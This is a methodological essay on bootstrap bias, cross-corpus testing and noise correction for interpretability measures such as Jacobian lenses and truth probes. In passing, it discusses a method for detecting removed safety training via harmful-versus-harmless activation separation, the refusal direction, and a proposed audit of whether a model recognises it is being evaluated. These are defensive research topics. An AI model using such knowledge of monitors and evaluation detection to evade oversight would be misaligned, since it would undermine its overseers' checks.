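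### Statistics that are too high to begin with

The best of several noisy values is too high on average, because choosing it favours upward errors. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, measured how well word similarities in a small model agree with human ratings. The average correlation over five tests was 0.050 at the final layer and 0.128 when they chose the best layer separately for each test. Choosing layers the same way raised the score of an untrained model from −0.007 to 0.028.

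Some of the trained model's gain may be real, since a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through scored 0.082. But when the researchers used a separate set of ratings to choose the layer, the average score on the other four tests was only 0.044.

Rerunning the choice in every resample, as the second step requires, captures the variability the choice adds but doesn't remove the bias. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four versions of a prompt, and recomputes the whole gap in each resample. Suppose all four versions had a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors on 500 questions. The best and worst would still differ by about 3.7 percentage points on average. Resampling adds more noise, which would raise the average gap to about 5.2 points. In the actual study, the four versions share their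 questions, so the gap from chance alone is probably smaller.

The distance between two corpora has the same bias. Let $D$ be the true squared distance between the values that a recipe converges to for Wikipedia and for software pages, and let $V$ be the sum of the two fits' expected squared errors. The observed squared distance is $D+V$ on average, and the resampled one is about $D+2V$. Even if the two corpora have the same effect, so that $D=0$, every resampled distance will be above zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of corpus dependence.

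For a squared distance between averages, subtracting the mean of the resampled values from twice the observed value removes the bias, since $2(D+V)-(D+2V)=D$. For a maximum, the same correction removes only part of the bias. In the example with four prompts, it lowers the 3.7 points to about 2.2, when the right answer is 0. It is safer to choose the layer or direction on one part of the data and measure it on another. Each document must be assigned to a part before resampling, or copies of it could end up in both.

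### An estimate outside its own interval

A percentile interval doesn't have to contain the estimate it accompanies. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gives an example. The method measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in a model's activations to detect whether the model has lost its safety training. It uses 16 matched pairs, such as a request for help building an explosive and one for help building a birdhouse. At each candidate layer, it takes the difference of means as the direction, projects all the prompts onto it, and divides the gap between the two groups by their pooled standard deviation. It then reports the layer with the largest separation.

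For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the separation was 8.37 standard deviations, but the 95% interval from 1,000 resamples ran from 3.64 to 7.95.

Messenger attributes this to selection, since the direction and layer suit these 16 pairs. That is a good reason to think 8.37 is too high, but it doesn't explain why the resamples are lower, because repeating the selection in a resample raises that estimate too. It also doesn't explain why the estimates for two base models, which have had no safety training, fall below their intervals (0.69, with an interval of 0.76 to 2.70, and 0.48, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.63).

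Duplicated prompts could explain both patterns. In the original fit, every prompt has the same weight, so each shifts the direction toward itself about equally. In a resample, a prompt that appears three times shifts the direction three times as much, so its activation lies further along the direction than those of the other prompts. This increases the spread within each group and lowers the separation. The resampled means are also noisier, which tends to push them further apart and raise the separation.

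Whether resampling lowers or raises the estimated separation depends on how many directions share the noise. Suppose the two groups come from the same normal distribution, so their true separation is zero. With 16 pairs and noise spread evenly over 500 directions, the original estimate is about 8 and a typical resample gives about 4.5. With noise in only five directions, the original is about 0.8 and a typical resample gives about 1.1. High estimates can therefore fall above their bootstrap intervals, and low ones below.

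This explanation assumes that each resample recomputed the direction. Messenger describes resampling "cached activation projections", which may mean that the direction stayed fixed. But resampling fixed projections should give values close to the original estimate, so it would be very unlikely to produce an interval entirely below 8.37.

The invented example also shows that 16 pairs can produce a separation of 8 from noise alone. The result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct isn't necessarily noise, because the same prompts gave low scores for the base models and so don't automatically produce high ones. But neither the estimate nor the interval measures how much of the separation would remain on new prompts.

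Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval as the more honest figure. Only two of the seven instruction-tuned models then stay above the method's pass mark of 3.5, compared with six under the original estimates. For the two base models, however, the lower end is higher than the original estimate, so reporting it isn't always the conservative choice. Messenger also suggests choosing the direction by cross-validation, which addresses the cause. For instance, one could choose the layer and direction on 12 pairs, measure the separation on the other four, and rotate until every pair has been tested. In the example with no real difference, the average separation on the test pairs would be zero.

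### What an interval covers

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the resampling reproduces.

| Each resample draws | Variation covered | Variation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, with the same seed | Sampling noise | Seeds, corpora |
| Documents, with a new seed | Fit noise | Corpora |
| Documents and concept words | Sampling noise and the choice of words | Seeds, corpora |
| Corpora, then documents and a new seed | Fit noise and differences between corpora | Corpora unlike those sampled |

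Karmakar and Chatterjee explain that their intervals describe sampling variation in the data they used and don't cover other datasets, models or sets of prompts. For Phi-4-mini, the gap between the best and worst prompt on SST-2, a set of film reviews, was 0.084, with an interval of 0.050 to 0.120. On AG News, a set of news articles, the same model had a gap of 0.374. This is far outside the SST-2 interval but doesn't contradict it, because that interval applies only to the film reviews.

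A bootstrap over English web pages could give a very narrow interval for a token's direction in a Jacobian lens, but the token's direction in a lens fitted on Chinese pages could still lie far outside that interval.

To put an interval on the difference between two named corpora, the researcher resamples the documents of each corpus separately, refits the estimate on each, and records the difference each time. This works for signed quantities such as a cluster score or a coordinate, but distances need the bias correction. The result applies only to those two corpora.

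### Resampling corpora

A claim about corpora in general needs a two-stage bootstrap. Each replicate samples corpora with replacement, then samples documents with replacement within each chosen corpus, and refits. Feng and Frank apply the same two stages to three random draws of training text with several seeds per draw, resampling the draws and then the seeds within them. They train a new model on each draw, so their study measures something different from a refit on a fixed model. They warn that having three draws limits the precision of their intervals.

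Three corpora give $3^3=27$ equally likely ordered resamples. Six contain all three corpora, 18 contain two, and three contain only one, repeated three times. Suppose the cluster scores are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and have negligible fit noise. The average is 0.20 in one resample out of 27, or 3.7%, and 0.30 in another 3.7%. Both percentages are above 2.5%, so the 95% interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest.

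That range is much too narrow. If the three corpora are random draws from a larger population, there is a 25% chance that all three fall on the same side of its median, so the nominal 95% interval contains the median only 75% of the time. A standard $t$ interval runs from 0.13 to 0.37 instead of 0.20 to 0.30. It accounts for having only three values, but assumes that the estimate is normally distributed across corpora.

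An interval for the amount of variation between corpora is even less useful. In the three resamples that contain only one corpus, that variation is zero apart from fit noise. Those three make up 11% of all resamples, so the lower end of the interval will be near zero however much the corpora differ.

With only three corpora, it is better to report each one with its own document-level interval. The two-stage bootstrap is much more reliable with more corpora. With ten, its standard error is only about 5% too small. When Feng and Frank test whether models predict speech from their own child's home better than speech from other homes, they resample 16 children, which is a firmer basis than three corpora. The second stage also matters less when there are many corpora. The differences between the corpora's estimates already include fit noise, so resampling the documents as well partly counts that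 noise twice.

### Crossed resampling

Two-stage resampling suits data in which each document belongs to one corpus. Other designs combine every item of one type with every item of another. For example, a cluster score depends on a sample of documents and a list of animal words, and every document can affect the vector of every word. If the claim is about animals in general, not just the listed ones, each resample should draw documents and words independently and use every combination of the drawn documents and words.

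*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses this kind of resampling to test language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The test combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three questions to get 6,000 answers. Accuracy differed roughly tenfold between some words, so the 300 answers for one word are far from independent. If their correlation were 0.2, intervals from resampling single answers would be almost eight times too narrow.

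The researchers resampled whole words in one test, and words, prompts and questions together in another. Their ranking of confidence measures hardly changed. On one model, the best measure beat a simpler one in 100% of resamples when they resampled only words, and in 98.1% when they resampled all three.

Crossed resampling tends to overstate noise that is specific to one combination of items, counting its variance about three times when there are two types of item. But it doesn't overstate the uncertainty that comes from having very few items of one type. Torrielli and colleagues have only three questions, so one resample in nine uses a single question throughout, and none can show how a fourth question would change the result. Repeating the comparison for each question separately would at least show whether the ranking depends on one of them.

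## Refitting and testing on held-out corpora

Researchers need a second corpus to test how an estimate would change on a kind of text missing from their sample, because resampling only reuses the text they already have. They can use the second corpus in two ways. In a transfer test, they fit the estimate on corpus A and score it on corpus B. In a reappearance test, they refit the estimate on B and compare the two fits. A paper might report either result as "the direction generalises", but a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

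### Transfer and reappearance

A direction fitted on one corpus can classify statements in another accurately even when refitting on the second corpus gives a very different direction. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. In Wikipedia sentences, false statements centre on (0, 0) and true ones on (1, 0), so the difference of means gives the direction (1, 0). In software documentation, true statements also happen to be more formal and centre on (1, 3), while false ones stay at (0, 0). The Wikipedia direction, with a cutoff at 0.5, classifies over 99% of the software statements correctly. But refitting on the software statements gives the direction (1, 3), whose cosine with the Wikipedia direction is only 0.32.

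The reverse happens if all the activations shift together. Suppose that in fiction, false statements centre on (2, 0) and true ones on (3, 0). A refit gives (1, 0) again, but the Wikipedia cutoff labels nearly every fiction statement true. A transfer test therefore needs a rule on whether the researcher may reset the cutoff on the new corpus.

The London example from He and colleagues shows the first pattern in a real model, though only on one prompt. The English lens transferred to Chinese text, giving the right city on a Chinese prompt, but the lens refitted on Chinese ranked a different token first.

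Transfer scores are easy to misread without a refit for comparison. These accuracies are invented, with new documents in every test:

| Probe fitted on | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on software |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 92% | 80% |
| Software | 85% | 81% |

The Wikipedia probe scores 12 points lower on software statements than on Wikipedia text. This is mostly because the software statements are harder to classify, since a probe fitted on software does only one point better on them. The software probe transfers less well, scoring seven points below the Wikipedia probe on Wikipedia text.

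A monitor that flags false statements in new kinds of text only needs to work on held-out corpora without being refitted. To support a claim about the angle between two concepts, refitting their directions on those corpora must give the same angle again, because many different angles are compatible with a good test score.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about corpus dependence. It studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by choosing a neuron in the final layer and finding the sentences in a large dataset that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but a different dataset could suggest a different pattern for the same neuron.

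A neuron is one coordinate of the activation, so it requires no fitting and is the same for every dataset. But the description a researcher infers from one dataset can fail to transfer to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of common corpora, each of which covers a small slice of possible English sentences. They distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only locally or within one dataset, and they recommend running experiments on several datasets.

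Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, found a related problem in learned dictionaries. They studied the refusal direction, which is the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests and affects whether the model refuses. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction well from a few features, but one trained on chat transcripts for the same model gave a sparser and more faithful reconstruction. Changing the seed alone can change much of a dictionary, so such a comparison is most convincing with several seeds per dataset.

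### Choosing the sources

A claim about English prose needs sources such as encyclopedia articles, news, fiction and general web pages. A claim about the model's activations in general also needs dialogue, program code and at least one other language. Ostrow and colleagues used unusually varied text in their study of individual Jacobians, taking six prompts from each of 16 public datasets that included Wikipedia in six languages, Python, JavaScript, database queries, mathematical web pages and dialogues.

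Six prompts per source were enough to compare individual Jacobians with a pooled average, but a separate lens fitted to each source's six prompts would be very noisy. For a direction with a context coherence of 0.5, the relative error after six independent prompts is at least 71%.

It helps to include some pairs of similar corpora and some that differ in one main respect. English and Chinese web pages differ in language and script, and probably also in topic. He and colleagues therefore fitted another lens on German, which shares a script with English, and excluded words that look alike in both languages. With 100 texts per lens, the English and German lenses disagreed on the top token for 80% of prompts at the earliest layer tested on Qwen3.5-9B, the same rate as the English and Chinese lenses. At the last layer tested, the rates were 29% for English and German and 62% for English and Chinese.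 So a difference in script isn't necessary for strong disagreement, at least at the earlier layers. Fitting the lenses on translations of the same documents would also hold the topics fixed.

Testing several corpora need not take much more compute than a standard fit. He et al. used about 11 GPU-hours to fit a Jacobian lens on 100 texts, and estimate that the usual 1,000 would take about 110. The same 110 hours would be enough to fit ten lenses on 100 texts each, with two disjoint samples from each of five corpora. Each lens would be noisier than one fit on 1,000 texts, but comparing the two lenses from each corpus would give an estimate of that noise.

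### Changing only the text

The fits should differ only in their text, so they should use the same number of documents. Matching the number matters even more for recipes that pull small samples toward a default value. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) gives an example from outside model internals, using a method that predicts hidden words from counts of nearby word pairs and relies on overall word frequencies when a context is rare. Quadrupling the text reduced the disagreement between two fits by only 5–40%, while the usual $1/n$ rule for squared distances predicts 75%.

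More text made each count more precise, but it also made the predictor rely more on the counts. With little text, both fits stayed close to the same default, so they looked similar. Ridge regression also pulls estimates toward a default, so ridge fits to small samples from two very different corpora could look similar too. Repeating the comparison at several sample sizes would reveal this.

Passage length in tokens should match across corpora, and filtering by characters would not ensure this for English and Chinese. The Qwen3-8B lens in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used texts longer than 200 characters. In English, 200 characters is roughly 45 tokens, so a text can pass this filter and still be much shorter than the 128-token limit. In Chinese, a token often covers only one or two characters, so most texts that pass would come close to the limit.

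The first few tokens of a sequence often have abnormally large activations. If one corpus consists of whole short documents and the other of extracts from the middle of long ones, the fits may therefore differ partly because the passages begin differently. Cutting every passage the same way avoids this.

Chat templates cause a related problem. A template with 20 tokens of fixed markers takes up about 16% of a 128-token window. If only the dialogue corpus has the template, its difference from Wikipedia may come mostly from the template. The researcher can apply the template to every corpus or to none, and comparing the results of both would show how much the template affects the geometry.

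A filter can also affect corpora unequally. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out positions whose next token isn't made of letters or digits. Program code is full of brackets and operators, so the same rule would remove many more positions from code than from prose. Sampling an equal number of the remaining positions from each corpus restores the balance.

The error in a word vector depends on the number of times the word occurs as well as the number of documents. If "python" occurs 500 times in the software pages and five times in the fiction, its fiction vector will have about ten times the error of its software vector, assuming individual occurrences vary equally in both.

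Murphy and Brostow ran one experiment with closely matched corpora. They had four chat models write 128 tokens about each of 161 kinds of object, once when asked to imagine what the object looks like and once when asked to describe it in general. They then fitted Jacobian lenses on the resulting texts, which differed only through the request. Lenses fitted on the imagined scenes agreed more with image classifiers than those fitted on the general descriptions, by 0.009 on a nearest-neighbour score, with an interval that included zero, and by 0.016 on debiased CKA, with an interval that didn't. Any effect on this agreement was small, though the experiment doesn't show how far apart the two sets of lenses were.

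He and colleagues propose a similar design for safety audits. It would hold language and task fixed, vary how often the fitting text discusses oversight, and check if this changes whether the model appears, through the lens, to recognise an evaluation.

### Documents in both corpora

Two corpora with different names can contain the same documents. The Pile, for example, includes English Wikipedia, and web crawls pick up many copies of Wikipedia articles.

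Shared documents make a reappearance test too easy to pass. If two equal-sized samples have 20% of their documents in common, those documents cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, so the measured distance is only 80% of the distance between the averages of the remaining documents. Shared documents also make transfer look better than it is. A probe that correctly classifies 70% of new statements and 100% of the statements used to fit it would score 76% on a test set with 20% overlap.

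Exact matching misses copies with a new title or a different date. A common remedy is to search for long runs of words that occur in both corpora, such as 13 in a row, and remove one of the two documents that share a run. In code, this rule may flag thousands of unrelated files that share a licence notice, so the researcher should strip such notices first. The rule also can't detect translations. The search should come before any division into fitting and test sets, or copies may end up in both. A researcher who removes Wikipedia pages from a web corpus should describe it in the paper as web text without Wikipedia.

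### When a corpus stops being held out

A researcher might fit a direction on Wikipedia at each of 30 layers and report the layer where it agrees best with a refit on software pages. Because the researcher used the software pages to choose the layer, those pages are no longer held out, even though the Wikipedia fit didn't use them. The reported agreement is therefore probably too high. Changing a token filter after seeing a poor result on software has the same effect, even without an automated search.

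Krishna avoids this by using each document for only one purpose. It uses one group of documents to set the fixed parts of the predictor, another to forecast how much two fits should disagree, two more to produce the fits, and a last group as test inputs. All the groups come from the same source, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of text, but a researcher could assign whole corpora to these purposes in the same way. For example, they could tune the recipe on news, fit on Wikipedia and software, and keep dialogue for a single final test.

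A researcher with few corpora can instead rotate the test corpus. With five corpora, for example, the researcher tunes the recipe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each has been the test corpus once. The recipe may differ between rounds, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the tuning.

The tools used to measure a difference can also depend on a corpus. To compare lenses, He and colleagues train a dictionary on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which doesn't depend on the text used to fit either lens. But the training gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English Wikipedia, so the dictionary may reconstruct English tokens better than Chinese ones.

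### The text ablation on Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* briefly discusses whether the fitting text matters. Besides the default pretraining-like text, the researchers tried fitting on restricted distributions and leaving out some token positions. They report that "none of these yielded a meaningful improvement over the default".

This suggests that people can fit a working lens without a specially chosen corpus, but it isn't evidence that the geometry stayed the same. The summary doesn't include the names or scores of the restricted corpora, and "no meaningful improvement" would also be true if a restricted lens had performed worse. Leaving out token positions changes the recipe, so only the restricted distributions are relevant to corpus dependence.

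Equal performance scores wouldn't show that the geometry is the same, because performance can stay flat while the geometry changes. In *JLD*, fitting on ten images instead of 100 changed the subspace but changed each of the two performance scores by less than 0.002. A reappearance test on Sonnet 4.5 would compare the default and restricted lenses directly, and would also compare two default lenses fitted on separate texts to measure the fit noise.

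Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to Sonnet on a Chinese prompt, found English words in the intermediate layers, and took them as evidence that the model was computing in English. He and colleagues applied two lenses, one fitted on English text and one on Chinese, to the same Qwen3.5-9B activations. For 39 of 80 prompts, the most common script among the top tokens across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, and it didn't appear in controls whose answers were digits or names written the same way in both languages. Refitting the Sonnet lens on Chinese text would show whether its English words also depend on the fitting corpus.

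### What reappears when the top token changes

Different top tokens can have similar meanings. He et al. used their dictionary to split each token's score into contributions from shared features, so the same feature could contribute to both "London" and its Chinese equivalent. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses chose different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both choices on 75%. At layer 21, the same feature contributed most to both on only 26%.

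On Ministral-3-8B, the full lists of contributions had an average cosine of 0.98–0.99 between lenses fitted on different texts in the same language, and about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task scored below 0.10. Much of the meaning therefore stayed the same across languages, but the remaining difference was far larger than the fit noise.

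A score that counts words in both English and Chinese should be less sensitive to the fitting corpus. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counts words related to falsehood among a lens's top ten tokens, using a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words. A switch from "false" to its Chinese equivalent wouldn't change this count. The count could still rise with a Chinese-fitted lens because the list has more Chinese words than English ones.

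Language also affects lenses fitted by ridge regression, not just Jacobian lenses. English and Chinese ridge lenses disagreed on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of prompts at the same four layers of Qwen3.5-9B, but this comparison had no same-language refits to measure how much of the disagreement was fit noise.

More similar corpora may produce smaller differences. When Murphy and Brostow replaced WikiText-103 with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the agreement between Pythia-410M's lens and those of other models changed by at most 0.02. This supports their claim about agreement between models. It is weaker evidence that the two Pythia lenses were alike, because two lenses can agree equally well with a third and still differ from each other. Debiased CKA behaves like a cosine, so two lenses that each scored 0.78 with the same third lens could in principle score as low as 0.22 with each other.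 The shared unembedding matrix makes such a low score unlikely, but comparing the two lenses directly would be a better test. Murphy and Brostow had already measured the noise level for this comparison by fitting lenses on separate halves of the text, which gave rank correlations of 0.98–1.00 across 14 models.

### Comparing released lenses

Researchers have published Jacobian lenses fitted on many kinds of text, but comparing the following three would not isolate corpus dependence, because they also differ in model and sample size. The Sonnet 4.5 lens was fitted on 1,000 pretraining-like sequences. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, published on Hugging Face for a model with about 950 billion parameters, was fitted on 250 passages from WikiText-103. A lens for Qwen3.6-27B was fitted on 25 passages, mainly from the Pile. All three use sequences of 128 tokens.

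Even for the same model, a lens fitted on 25 passages has about six times the error of one fitted on 1,000, so the two lenses could differ considerably if the corpus had no effect.

The recipes also use different targets, with the Sonnet and Qwen lenses measuring effects on the second-to-last layer and the Inkling lens measuring effects on the last. In *JLD*, the choice of target mattered more than the choice of images. Changing the target from the final output to the next block reduced the overlap with the usual lens to 0.510, while lenses fitted on either half of the images had overlaps of at least 0.935.

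The Inkling release includes the two lenses fitted on separate sets of 125 passages, so anyone can check its fit noise. The median CKA between the two lenses at the same layer is 0.997. Testing for corpus dependence would require fitting a matching pair on code or dialogue, which would take about 300 GPU-hours at the reported speed, the same as the original pair.

Some studies instead keep one lens and change the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a lens on 616 generic texts with the base version of OLMo-3-7B, then applies it to three later versions without refitting. The fitting text stays the same, so differences between versions can't come from a change of corpus. But further training may have changed how the later layers use an activation, which would make the old lens less accurate on the new model. Refitting the lens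 on the same 616 texts for each version would show how large this effect is.

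## Calculating the two components from a grid of fits

A researcher can separate corpus dependence from fit noise by running one recipe many times in a grid. The distance between fits on the same corpus measures the noise, and subtracting it from the distance between fits on different corpora gives the corpus dependence.

The grid contains several corpora, at least two disjoint sets of documents ("splits") from each, and one or more seeds per split if the recipe uses a seed. For example, three corpora with four splits each and two seeds per split make 24 fits. Every split should contain the same number of documents, every fit should have its own seed, and the corpora should match in passage length and formatting.

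### Subtracting the noise

Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ are fits on two splits of Wikipedia, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are fits on two splits of software pages. Each is a vector, with a lens matrix treated as one long vector. The recipe settles on $\theta_A$ for Wikipedia and $\theta_B$ for software, and a single fit has an expected squared error of $V_A$ or $V_B$. If the four errors are independent, then

$$\mathbb E\lVert A_1-A_2\rVert^2=2V_A,\qquad \mathbb E\lVert B_1-B_2\rVert^2=2V_B,$$

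$$\mathbb E\lVert A_i-B_j\rVert^2=\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2+V_A+V_B.$$

Krishna derives the same factor of two for predictors fitted to two corpora from one population. The distance between corpora includes the noise of one fit from each, so the amount to subtract is half the sum of the two within-corpus squared distances:

$$\hat D=\frac14\sum_{i,j}\lVert A_i-B_j\rVert^2-\frac12\Big(\lVert A_1-A_2\rVert^2+\lVert B_1-B_2\rVert^2\Big).$$

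On average, $\hat D$ equals $D=\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the two settled values.

The same formula works for some other measures, such as subspace overlap, because the squared distance between the projection matrices of two $k$-dimensional subspaces is $2k$ times one minus their overlap. If the overlap is 0.95 between Wikipedia fits, 0.93 between software fits and 0.80 across the two corpora, the difference between the corpora accounts for $0.20-\tfrac12(0.05+0.07)=0.14$ of the 0.20 in lost overlap.

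The same calculation works for disagreement rates, because a lens's top token can be written as a vector with a 1 for that token and zeros elsewhere. Half the squared distance between two such vectors is 0 if the lenses agree and 1 if they don't. He et al.'s lenses for Ministral-3-8B disagreed on at least 64% of prompts across languages and at most 10% within a language, so subtracting the within-language rate leaves at least 54 percentage points at every layer tested.

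### Multiplying two differences

Another way to remove the noise is to compute the difference between the corpora twice, from separate splits, and take the inner product:

$$(A_1-B_1)\cdot(A_2-B_2).$$

Each difference is $\theta_A-\theta_B$ plus its own noise. If the two noises are independent, their product averages to zero, so the dot product of the two differences averages to $D$. The mean of this dot product and $(A_1-B_2)\cdot(A_2-B_1)$ is exactly $\hat D$, so the subtraction and the averaged product are the same calculation.

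The splits must be independent for the noise to average to zero in the product. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ share a quarter of their documents, and so do $B_1$ and $B_2$, part of the noise is the same in both differences. The product then includes the square of this shared noise, which does not average to zero, so the estimate is too high by a quarter of $V_A+V_B$. Seeds can cause the same error. If both Wikipedia fits use seed 1 and both software fits use seed 2, the effect of changing the seed appears in both differences and counts as corpus dependence.

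The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers estimate distances between noisy patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) uses the product to remove the upward bias that noise gives to squared distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a general method for testing which computational model best predicts the distances between brain responses to different images. The statistics in the 2023 paper are the closest precedent for the grid, with people in place of corpora, images in place of concept words, and repeated recordings in place of splits.

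With more than two splits per corpus, the estimate is the average over all pairs of splits. Four splits give six pairs in each corpus, and each split appears in three of them, so the products aren't independent. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) notes the same dependence for the brain data. Treating the pairs as independent measurements would generally make the standard error too small.

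### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average squared distance is 0.024 between fits on the same corpus and 0.060 between fits on different corpora. The variance of a single fit is half of 0.024, or 0.012. Subtracting the same-corpus distance, which is due to noise, from the different-corpus distance gives $\hat D=0.060-0.024=0.036$.

Halving this gives a corpus variance of 0.018. The halving puts both components on the same scale, because the expected squared distance between two independent draws from any distribution is twice its variance. Corpus dependence then makes up $0.018/(0.018+0.012)=60\%$ of the total.

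The order of operations matters. Taking square roots first and then subtracting would give $0.245-0.155=0.090$, less than half of the correct distance, $\sqrt{0.036}\approx0.190$.

Now suppose the researcher repeats the grid with four times as much text in every split:

| | Original text | Four times the text |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a corpus | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Squared distance between corpora | 0.060 | 0.042 |
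| Fit variance | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Corpus variance | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Corpus share of the total | 60% | 86% |

The model responds to the two corpora exactly as before, but the corpus share has risen from 60% to 86%. A laboratory with more compute would therefore report a higher share than a smaller group studying the same model and corpora. Papers should report the corpus variance and the size of the estimate alongside the share. If the fitted vectors have a length of about 1, the two corpora differ by 19% of that length in both versions of the grid.

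More text reduces the noise less when a recipe pulls small samples toward a default. In Krishna's word predictor, for example, seeing a rare context four times as often can lower the variance by only 36%. That drop would reduce the fit variance in the example to about 0.0077 and raise the corpus share to 70%, if the corpus variance stayed at 0.018. The corpus variance would probably also grow, because fits that rely less on a common default can differ more.

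### A share measured on robot corpora

Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, calculate a corpus share for 136 collections of robot navigation data. A separate program, called the demonstrator, produced each collection. The researchers showed each demonstrator 24 scenes, changed only the goal, and recorded how often its first move changed. They then estimated reliability as

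$$1-\frac{\text{average sampling variance within a corpus}}{\text{observed variance between corpora}}.$$

The observed variance between corpora includes sampling noise, so this is the same ratio as the 60% above. The result was 0.802, with an interval of 0.688 to 0.859, so about a fifth of the observed variance between corpora was noise from using only 24 scenes. For the 80 corpora held out when the predictors were developed, the ratio was 0.766, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.853.

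The score describes demonstrators' behaviour rather than a model's geometry, but its estimated corpus share has the same weaknesses as any other. The share depends on the number of scenes, and with four times as many, the same corpora would have had a reliability of about 0.94. It also depends on which corpora the researchers include, and these demonstrators ranged from 10 to 50,000 training episodes, which probably made the corpora unusually different. The formula for the within-corpus variance treats the 24 scenes as interchangeable draws, so any further dependence among them could make the reliability too high.

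High reliability also didn't make the score useful for choosing data. When Serikbayev and colleagues added it to a simpler predictor, its 16 top-ranked corpora produced robots that made 81.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 83.8% without the score. The interval for this difference included zero.

### Several corpora and seeds

A full grid separates seed noise from sampling noise as well. Let $q_\varepsilon$ be the variance between seeds on the same split, $q_\delta$ the variance between the averages of different splits of the same corpus, and $q_\kappa$ the variance between the averages of different corpora. With $S$ splits per corpus and $R$ seeds per split, the three components are

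$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=q_\varepsilon,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}=q_\delta-\frac{q_\varepsilon}{R},\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{corpus}}=q_\kappa-\frac{q_\delta}{S}.$$

Each subtraction removes the noise left over after averaging. The corpus component doesn't involve $q_\varepsilon$, so one seed per split is enough to estimate that component alone. With two corpora, two splits and one seed, the last formula gives $\hat D/2$, as in the example.

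Feng and Frank trained 144 small models in a grid of this shape, using speech from 16 children's homes, three random draws of text per child and three seeds per draw. On a grammar test, scores varied much less between children than between draws and training runs (a variance ratio of 0.13). But all 16 children's models predicted new speech from their own child's home better than new speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. These numbers don't apply to refits of a fixed model. However, the results show that one grid can give a small corpus component for one summary and a clear corpus effect for another, so a researcher needs to run the calculation separately for each geometric claim.

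### Correcting correlations for unreliability

Noise shrinks a correlation, so correcting for noise requires division instead of subtraction. The correction described earlier divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two fits' reliabilities.

Suppose word distances have a reliability of 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.86 on software, and the two corpora's distances correlate at 0.70. The corrected value is

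$$\frac{0.70}{\sqrt{0.90\times0.86}}\approx0.80.$$

The denominator, 0.88, is the correlation we would expect if the corpora had no effect. Neuroscientists call this kind of limit a noise ceiling, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) warns that it is harder to estimate than it appears.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the correction to compare models. It fits a separate truth direction for each category of fact and checks whether the directions have the same arrangement in 14 models. It estimates each model's reliability by refitting the directions on different samples of sentences. The corrected agreement averaged 0.798 over the 91 pairs of models, so noise in the fits is unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement.

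The correction can mislead in several ways, most simply when the reliabilities come from smaller fits than the ones being compared. If two full fits have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, fits on half the text have reliabilities of about 0.82 and 0.75. Correcting the full-size correlation with these smaller values would give 0.89 instead of 0.80 and understate the corpus dependence by almost half.

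Low reliabilities cause much larger errors. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two difficulty scores for training images, with two seeds and about 500 images from each of 100 classes. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result.

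Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this. Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is still infinite, even if one discards the negative reliabilities. They instead correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and use the upper ends of the confidence intervals in the denominator. In a simulation with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. In the example above, upper limits of 0.93 and 0.90 would give a corrected correlation of 0.77. The method corrects too little by design, so that it never produces an absurd value.

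Errors that the two fits share raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. When Li and Ni computed both difficulty scores from the same training run, the scores' errors correlated at 0.28. Wikipedia and software fits could also share errors if they use the same seed or if their corpora have some documents in common.

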